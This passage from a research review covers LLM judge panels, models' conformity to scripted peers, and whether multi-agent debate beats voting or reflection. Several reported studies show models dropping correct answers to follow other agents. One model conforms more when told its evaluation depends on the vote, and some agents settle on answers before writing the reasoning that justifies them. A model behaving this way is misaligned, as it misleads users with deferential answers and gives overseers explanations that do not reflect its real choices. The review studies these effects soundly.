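Questions with checkable answers give similar results. Chen reports average correlations ranging from 0.25 for graduate-level science to 0.53 for mathematics, which would give a panel of nine between 3.0 and 1.7 effective votes. Those models were answering questions, not judging answers, so the figures for judges could differ.

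A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. The average judge in Kohli's panel was right on about 68% of the MNLI items, four points below the panel as a whole. The best judge matched or beat the panel, but that judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and nobody could have known which to choose without the correct answers.

In *SynthAVE*, the panel scored about 95% and its best member 92.1%, but the comparison favours the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with the label assigned when the item was generated. On those items, the panel was automatically marked right and any judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12. Allowing for such errors would lower the panel's score to about 93%, while the best judge's score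 could rise or fall.

Measuring a panel's independence doesn't require a large answer key. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key by giving two judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written verdicts. It misses errors that involve no contradiction.

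## Does a model keep a correct answer when other agents disagree?

Unlike the judges on a panel, agents in most teams read what the others wrote before they answer, so a wrong majority can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The usual test for this comes from a psychology experiment in the 1950s. Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people followed the actors on about 32% of these trials, but on only about 5.5% when one ally gave the right answer.

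The version for language models uses scripted peers. The model first answers a question alone, then answers it again with a few added lines reporting that other participants chose, say, option A.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested this on four small open models with up to nine peers. All four followed the majority to some degree, most often on questions where they had been least confident. When the peers gave different wrong answers instead of the same one, Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely fell, so the larger drop with unanimous peers came from their agreement and not from the longer prompt.

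Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, which tests a model on 3,299 reasoning questions alongside six peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1-405B abandoned 10.0%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9% when the peers had answered earlier questions correctly.

### What a wrong majority does

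Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open-weight models under 19 conditions and graded more than a million responses. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice, and SimpleQA, which gives no options. The prompt described the peers as other AI assistants.

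The table shows the percentage of a model's correct answers that it switched to the peers' wrong answer, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, stated with certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
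| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

When models abandoned a correct answer, they switched to the peers' answer 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% of the time on GPQA. If the extra text had only made them choose at random among the three wrong options, about a third of their new answers would have matched the peers' choice. On SimpleQA, 88% of the new answers reproduced the peers' answer exactly.

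One correct dissenter lowered the rate on all three sets. The improvement apparently came from seeing the right answer, rather than from the break in unanimity or having one fewer wrong peer. When the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer instead, models kept only about 1.5 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers than against a unanimous group, a difference that could be due to chance.

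A correct ally doesn't always help. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models against seven wrong peers and gave everyone group labels, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The models followed the majority 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.4% when it shared their colour and 4.2% when it had the other colour, although the colours meant nothing. Across three kinds of label, adding a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, adding a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

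The evidence on tone is contradictory. In the table, peers who said they were absolutely certain were less persuasive than peers who stated the answer plainly, for at least 21 of the 23 models on each set. Zhu and colleagues found that confident peers were more persuasive. The two studies used different models and different wordings, so neither result is strong evidence of how certainty affects persuasion in general.

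The short reason in the last row was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which could be said of any answer. Adding this reason raised conformity slightly on average, but only 12 to 16 of the 23 models conformed more, depending on the question set. An actual argument might raise conformity much more, and live debate can test that.

### Accuracy is a better guide than size

The averages combine very different results across models. When the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat changed 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat changed 83.7%.

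More accurate models gave up fewer correct answers on the multiple-choice sets, with correlations of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. The correlation was much stronger across MMLU's 57 subjects, at −0.92 between the models' average accuracy and their average conformity on each subject. The number of parameters a model uses for each token had no relation to conformity on any set.

On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly predicted conformity. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that a model can check its answer to a physics problem by reworking it, but that knowing many facts doesn't help it check another. Even Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice sets, gave up 63% of its correct SimpleQA answers.

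Weng and colleagues reported that larger models were more independent. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers and Qwen2-72B abandoned 28.9%. The two findings are probably compatible, because the larger model within a family is usually more accurate, but size predicts accuracy poorly across 19 families released over three years.

Lucky guesses inflate the rates at which models abandon correct answers on all the multiple-choice tests, because a model has little reason to defend a guess. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random among four options, lucky guesses make up (1 − p)/(3p) of its correct answers, where p is its overall accuracy. Average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, so up to 57% of the correct answers there could be guesses. On MMLU the share is about 12%.

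To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. But this filter removes both guesses and answers that the model knew but gave up easily, so the true rates for known answers probably lie between these figures and the unfiltered ones. Asking each question several times with the options reordered would identify guesses without involving peers.

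### The price of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo use two measures, because a model that ignored its peers completely would keep its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Resistance is the share of a model's initially correct answers that it keeps when peers unanimously assert a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its initially wrong answers that it corrects when peers unanimously assert the right one.

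Average resistance was 75% on MMLU, 41% on GPQA and 18% on SimpleQA, while average receptivity was 60%, 70% and 94%, respectively. Models copied their peers more often when they were less able to check the answer themselves, whether the peers were right or wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six methods meant to reduce conformity. The first two in the table come from Zhu and colleagues, the next two come from Weng and colleagues, and the last two are new. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with using no method.

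| Method | What it adds to the prompt | MMLU, resistance / receptivity | GPQA, resistance / receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and ignore the peers' framing | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 |
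| Reflection | Reconsider the question before answering | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 |

The first five methods require the model to answer immediately. Across these five and the no-method baseline, resistance falls roughly linearly as receptivity rises, and a straight line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance on each question set. Six points are few, but the same downward slope appears within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets. Reasoning before answering also falls on the line for GPQA and SimpleQA.

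Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to improve both measures, but it failed, probably because a model can't distinguish four assistants asserting a right answer from four asserting a wrong one. An instruction can make a model defer to its peers less often, but it can't identify when they are wrong.

Some of these are loose versions of the original methods. The original Question Distillation replaced the list of peer answers with a one-sentence summary, and the original Reflection had the model double-check an answer it had already given. The original methods might fall elsewhere on the line, or off it.

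Whether a trade like Reflection's is worth making depends on how often the peers are right. As an illustration, take a model that is right 75% of the time alone. Its peers always agree with one another, and they are right with probability q, whether or not the model is. Reflection saves 7.9% of the cases in which only the model is right and loses 15.3% of those in which only the peers are right:

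change in accuracy = 0.75 × (1 − q) × 0.079 − 0.25 × q × 0.153.

Reflection raises the model's accuracy only if its peers are right less than about 61% of the time. It adds 2.0 percentage points when peers are right 40% of the time and lowers accuracy by 1.9 points when they are right 80% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time when answering alone, the same trade-off gives a higher break-even point of about 82%.

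The assumption of independence is unrealistic because real peers share some of the model's errors. Without that assumption, Reflection helps if the model is right in more than about 66% of the disagreements in which one side is right. A designer could estimate that share from a few hundred questions with known answers.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that other agents can talk a model out of a correct answer more easily than out of a wrong one. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against six peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers were wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

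Hussain and Nielbo, by contrast, found that models on average corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up correct ones. On MMLU, the models corrected 60% of their wrong answers and gave up 25% of their correct ones, and the correction rate was also higher on GPQA and SimpleQA. This is the more natural result, since a model is usually less sure of the questions it gets wrong.

Qu and colleagues' average also combines very different models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it almost always copied its peers' answers. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%, so it mostly kept its own answers. An instruction to stand firm makes the same kind of difference within a single model.

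Qu and colleagues' study mainly compares unanimous peers with a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised corrections by only 19. The mixed group already favoured the right answer, which left less room for improvement than for harm.

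Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, likewise found that models usually lose more correct answers than they gain. In their quiz, each peer takes one of three roles at random, and only one role gives the right answer. Peers are therefore wrong two thirds of the time, so one would expect any model that listens to them to have a net loss.

### When working through the question helps

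Reasoning first was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, although neither increase was statistically significant over the whole set. Hussain and Nielbo then split the 57 subjects into 20 where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mostly require recall, such as history and law. Reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% in the first group, but changed neither by much in the second.

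They made this split after seeing the results, which usually weakens a finding. However, a rater who knew nothing about the study applied the same written criterion and agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. GPQA also contains problems whose answers a model could derive in principle, but these models rarely solved them, and a wrong derivation doesn't help a model resist peers who are wrong.

The increase in receptivity may have little to do with peers. The models gave their first answers immediately, without reasoning. If a model first gets an algebra problem wrong and then solves it step by step, the study counts this as a correction by peers, even if the model would have found the answer alone. The models did not reason without peers in any of the 19 conditions, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of peers. The advice to have an agent work out what it can before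 it reads other answers still applies.

Other studies found that reasoning helps models keep correct answers. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, it reduced conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Qu and colleagues found that it reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. They also had models reconsider in a separate final step, which made the models less likely to change their answers at all.

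### Giving in without being persuaded

In Hussain and Nielbo's test, the second prompt doesn't include the model's first answer, so "keeping" an answer means arriving at it again. Whether a model can see its earlier answer can greatly affect how often it gives in. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted peers then gave the answer to a different question. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers replaced that answer with a note saying only that an answer had been submitted.

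An agent that can read its own earlier answer may thus change it much less often than the scripted-peer averages suggest. But seeing that answer doesn't guarantee the agent will keep it, since the models that gave up 62.9% of their correct answers in Qu and colleagues' study could also see their first answers.

Ni and Zou also looked for signs that models which gave in had still worked out the original answer. For example, a model needs Spain as an intermediate step to get from the Sagrada Família to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions it. They used a method that translates a model's internal activations into the words it is disposed to produce, and checked whether the intermediate step was among the 100 highest-ranked. In Qwen3.5-4B, it appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The gap was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.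 With the earlier answer hidden, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four models.

These models had computed part of the right answer when they gave the wrong one. This doesn't show that they believed the right answer, because reading the question may be enough for a model to represent Spain internally. But when agents agree, their answers can still leave out information that at least one of them had.

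Some conformity is also unrelated to information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on matters such as whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave each model a preference and reported that its peers preferred the other option. Four models followed their peers more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it conformed much more when told that its vote would affect its performance evaluation. Neither change provides information about which option is better, and a system designer can leave such cues out.

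### Newer models and more tempting errors

Hussain and Nielbo switched off thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, wherever they could. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons and had the fourth-lowest conformity on MMLU, at 5.1%, as one might expect if thinking helps models keep their answers. Live discussion may be different. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a thinking model was more accurate alone than a non-thinking one but converged more tightly in debate.

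None of the 23 models was a frontier model, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. If higher accuracy helps a model keep its correct answers when other agents disagree, the best current models should give up few of them on broad multiple-choice tests, though they could still give up more on obscure facts. No scripted-peer test with an answer key appears to cover the newest commercial models.

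*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested six models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled each blank 100 times alone. It then chose from multiple-choice options, again 100 times, with and without reports of what other participants had picked.

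One test sentence describes how a student feels on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam, and the options include "dread" and "anxiety". GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" when it answered alone, but it chose "anxiety" in 96% of runs after five participants had done so. It never chose "excitement" after the participants had chosen that.

The averages show the same pattern. With ten participants, the share of runs in which a model picked the group's word rose by 30 percentage points when that word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and did not rise when it was very different. When the model had sometimes written the group's word itself, the rise was 49 points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

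"Anxiety" is a good answer, so choosing it isn't a reliability failure. But the experiment suggests that frontier models reject a group's answer when it is plainly wrong and follow the group when its answer is plausible. Hussain and Nielbo assigned the peers' wrong option on multiple-choice questions without regard to its plausibility. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that real models' mistakes tend to converge on the same tempting options, so a wrong majority of real models could be harder to resist than a scripted one.

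## Does debate correct errors or only produce agreement?

Unlike scripted peers, the agents in a debate can change their answers, so debate can correct errors as well as spread them. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most later studies follow. The agents are copies of one model. Each gives a first answer, then receives the others' responses with an instruction to use them as additional advice. The group's final answer is usually the one that most agents give.

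In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent calculated a total of 225 gems and a second calculated 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, for a total of 560. A round later it agreed with the second agent on 595, the correct total.

Du and colleagues ran three ChatGPT agents for two rounds of debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for biographies of computer scientists, where it shows the percentage of reference facts that ChatGPT judged consistent with the generated biography.

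| Test | One answer | One agent reflecting | Majority of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67 | 72 | 69 | 82 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77 | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| Biographies | 66 | 68 | not tested | 74 |
| MMLU | 64 | 58 | not tested | 71 |

"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" concludes that debate reduces hallucinations, because agents tend to disagree about doubtful facts and then correct or drop them. But its factual tests omit majority voting, on the grounds that individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU questions are multiple choice, so the agents' answers could have been counted as votes. On school mathematics, debate beat voting by only four problems in 100. The agents also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

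### Votes and second thoughts

Debate combines several agents' votes and lets each agent reconsider its answer, and either could raise accuracy without any exchange of arguments. In these tests, the voting agents didn't reconsider, and the reflecting agent worked alone. A reflection control includes both voting and reconsidering. It uses the same number of agents and rounds as the debate, but the agents reconsider without seeing each other's messages and then vote.

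A vote over the agents' first answers is a comparison that needs less computation, but it can only show that discussion didn't help. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) explains that if the vote does as well as the debate, the discussion added nothing, since the vote used only part of the debate's computation. If the debate does better, the extra computation may be the reason. To show that discussion helps, the method compared with debate must use at least as much computation.

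Debates use a lot of computation because agents have to read one another's messages. If K agents answer in each of T rounds, the same number of tokens would pay for a vote among

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of the tokens in a single run that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, three rounds and an r of 0.5, this comes to 9 + 6 = 15 answers. A vote among three agents would use only a fifth of the debate's tokens.

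Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, the system no longer did better when it was compared with several sampled answers instead of one.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compare debate with independent sampling, which the original factual tests did not do. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions per set and on 40 biographies. In the debates, three agents answered three times each, and the control used nine independent samples from the same model. The biography scores are the percentage of checkable claims that the reference articles supported.

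| Test | One answer | Debate | Nine independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the first three sets, but the nine-sample control did about as well as debate or better. On biographies, the task on which much of the original claim rested, debate added one point, compared with ten for the control. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the control, mostly because agents reread transcripts. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers, and accuracy stayed flat when Ferreira and colleagues extended debates to five rounds.

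### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. It represents an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads a round of answers, including its own, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

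Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong. Adding these to the weights gives 9 and 6, so the chance of a correct answer is still 60%. If all five agents happen to be right, the weights become 11 and 4, and the chance rises to 73%. If all five are wrong, the weights become 6 and 9, and the chance falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible debates, the gains and losses cancel out. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale.

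The result holds only if the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own, and the agent counts every answer equally, whatever reasons come with it. Copies of one model that start with the same weights and all read one another meet the first condition.

Debate can lower a group's accuracy even when it leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate keeps each agent at 60% but always makes them agree, the majority vote is right only 60% of the time, because all five votes are the same.

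Choi and colleagues' experiments are mostly consistent with this. Across seven question sets, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round. For five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a vote over the first answers was right 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.3% after two rounds of debate and 67.6% after five. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.9%, 73.8% and 70.5%. But Qwen's deficit after two rounds came entirely from the two mathematics sets; on the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%.

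The theory's weak point is its assumption about counting, which rules out the main argument for debate, that good reasons persuade agents more often than bad ones. In the model, a proof and a guess have the same effect. If right answers were more persuasive, accuracy would rise from round to round. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by making agents keep any correct answer they gave. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 83%, but applying this rule requires the answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) suggests using agents' stated confidence instead, which would push beliefs toward the truth if confident agents were right more often.

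### Answers that change without any peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of what happens in a debate is due to the peers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the study analysed 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again in three separate runs: once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

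In Hao and colleagues' reflection control, agents reconsidered their answers alone and changed 37% of them. In a second run, the agents saw their peers' choices and changed 46.9% of their answers. Without the control, the researchers might have attributed all of the changes in the second run to peers, but more than half of those answers had also changed in the control. Of the answers that had stayed the same in the control, agents switched 29.3% to a peer's answer in the second run.

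Following a peer corrected slightly more errors than it introduced. Of the 960 switches among otherwise stable answers, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Reading the peers' reasoning didn't improve this balance. The agents switched another 487 answers only after seeing the reasoning, and these switches corrected 146 errors and introduced 166.

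The table compares the results for individual agents and for the group.

| Condition | Individual answers right on disputed questions, % | Majority right on all questions, % | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reflection | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Compared with reflection, full debate used 57% more tokens and turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in group accuracy is about 0.6 points either way, so the test is unlikely to have missed a large benefit from this kind of debate.

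Debate can make individual agents more accurate without making the group's decisions more accurate. If three of five agents are right and the other two adopt their answer, average individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority vote was already correct. Reporting only individual accuracy can therefore make debate look useful when the group's decisions are no better.

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers without peers. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. In a side test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A reflection control should therefore use the same model and nearly the same instructions as the debate.

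### Unanimous wrong answers

If agents still disagree after a discussion, a system can refer the question to a person, but it has no such warning when all the agents give the same wrong answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore measured how often all three agents ended on the same wrong answer. They tested three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in debate and in a reflection control.

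After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were more common in debate than in reflection for all three models. The rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama (19.2% in debate, compared with 11.8% in reflection). Debate improved accuracy over a vote on the first answers by only 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama.

Many of these errors had majority support from the start. When the initial majority answer among the three Qwen agents was wrong, all three ended up agreeing on it 76% of the time under debate, compared with 54% under reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%.

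Debate produces more unanimous answers of every kind, so some increase in unanimous errors is expected. In twelve-round runs on 600 questions, three Qwen agents agreed 99.3% of the time in debate and 83.6% under reflection, and they were unanimously wrong 13.7% and 8.8% of the time. A unanimous answer was therefore wrong about 14% of the time after debate and 11% after reflection. These two figures are approximate because the error rates cover only the questions with an answer key. The difference is modest, and the greater loss is that debate nearly eliminated disagreement, which under reflection would have flagged about one question in six for a closer look.

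On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three debaters provided between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. This measure partly reflects how often the agents agreed, because agents that always give the same answer count as one vote even if that answer is always right. It shows that three agreeing debaters provide no more evidence than one, but it doesn't show that their answer is worse.

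### When the choice comes before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tested whether agents reason their way to a new answer. They interrupted agents that had just read the round's messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen changed its answer, this forced answer matched the final one 65% of the time in debate and 22% in reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma.

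In many of these cases, the agent seems to have settled on its choice on reading the messages, then written reasoning to justify it. So when an agent appears to work through a peer's argument and then changes its answer, the transcript is weak evidence of why it changed.

The agents may still have considered the arguments before changing their answers. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either a peer's answer or the peer's reasoning, the reasoning moved Qwen's preference more than twice as far. A model processes an argument as it reads, so it may respond to the content before writing anything.

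Bad arguments can also persuade models. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. Adding the argument raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the increases are more informative than the adoption rates themselves. The increases suggest that most scripted-peer tests, in which peers give empty reasons, understate how persuasive a wrong peer can be.

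### How groups lose correct answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten identical agents, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, work for three rounds on hard versions of GSM8K and MMLU. To control for the longer prompts that debate requires, they had some agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' messages.

Debate more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems, from 25.6% for a single answer to 58.8%. But the model reached 61.0% with reflection and 63.2% after reading about unrelated problems. Ministral-3-8B was right 48.3% of the time with reflection, 31.3% with unrelated text and 20.7% with debate. More than half of the drop from reflection to debate therefore appeared even when the added text had nothing to do with the problem. Across three models and two question sets, debate always scored below reflection,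 though the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reflection.

The researchers cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, so agents may often have read incomplete arguments. That makes this a harsh test of debate, but systems with many agents have to shorten messages somehow.

They also recorded how often each agent corrected a wrong answer or lost a right one from one round to the next. In Qwen's debates on the mathematics problems, agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and lost 6.9% of their right ones. The overall effect of those rates depends on how many answers are right to begin with. If 90% are right, agents correct about 1.9% of all answers in a round and change 6.2% from right to wrong, even though the correction rate is higher.

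According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, if agents correct a share g of their wrong answers and lose a share h of their right ones, a round of debate raises average accuracy only when accuracy beforehand is below g / (g + h). This break-even point is 73% for Qwen's rates and 13% for Ministral, which corrected 10.7% of its wrong answers and lost 70.0% of its right ones. The formula unrealistically assumes that the rates don't depend on how many peers are right, but it does explain why debate may help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

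A group can also vote for a wrong answer when one of its agents has the right one. At the end of Ministral's mathematics debates, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the group chose it on only 20.7%. Stated confidence would not have been a good way to identify the agents with the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna report extreme overconfidence in every configuration, and debate made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

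*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much larger gains on logic puzzles. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either, and the agents must work out who is who. With four characters, teams of three agents solved 17% of puzzles before debate and 69% after it. With eight characters, the share solved rose from 3% to 36%.

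However, the experiment had no reflection control, and the procedure changed in other ways between the two measurements. Agents first assigned every role at once, then discussed the characters one at a time. Taking the characters one at a time might have helped even an agent working alone. A separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties in the final vote.

In the same experiments, some models corrected a shared error far more often than others. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round as part of a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Agents that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time.

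### When a peer has the right answer

Debate can correct an error most easily when at least one agent already has the right answer. Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents that started out right with those that started out wrong but had a correct peer, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. After seeing their peers' answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. The agents were therefore more easily corrected than misled, which is evidence against the neutral updating in Choi and colleagues' model.

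But among the agents that kept their wrong answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer to learn from, and only 11% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers were correct. Agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Debate therefore worked best when most of the group already had the right answer, and a vote would usually have been enough.

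A team of different models has a better chance of including one that knows the answer. Du and colleagues tried this early on with ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Together the models solved 17 of 20 mathematics problems, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11. But the test was small, and Du and colleagues didn't compare the pair with repeated samples from a single model.

The best recent evidence comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who built 80 teams of three different models. In their debates, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Mixing models is a real advantage in debate, but voting with the same models was slightly more accurate. A vote over nine independent answers, three from each model, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the debates (95% confidence interval for the difference,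 0.5 to 1.6 points). The two results are compatible because nine answers can also outvote an error that won a majority of the first three, and debates sometimes overturn a correct majority.

Mixing models can improve voting itself. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote among three different models with 27 to 34 billion parameters was right on 93.4% of professional medicine questions, compared with 91.2% for a vote among five copies of one of the three, Qwen. Some of this gain may come from the other two models' medical knowledge rather than from diversity itself. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed debating teams mostly scored between the worst and the best teams of identical models. Someone who already knows which model is best for a task may therefore lose accuracy by adding weaker ones.

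Giving copies of one model different personas doesn't appear to be a good substitute for using different models. Du and colleagues reported that accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when their agents played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy on most tasks. Three nearly identical personas lowered it the most, by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The personas Ferreira and colleagues used were deliberately eccentric, though, and more ordinary ones might do less damage.

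Training may improve debate more than team design does. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of two kinds of small Qwen model, both trained for debate, gained an average of 5.0 points from debating and improved on all four question sets. Training could make agents respond more to right answers than to wrong ones, a bias that Choi and colleagues' model lacks. A reflection control for the trained team would show how much of the gain depends on the messages agents exchange.

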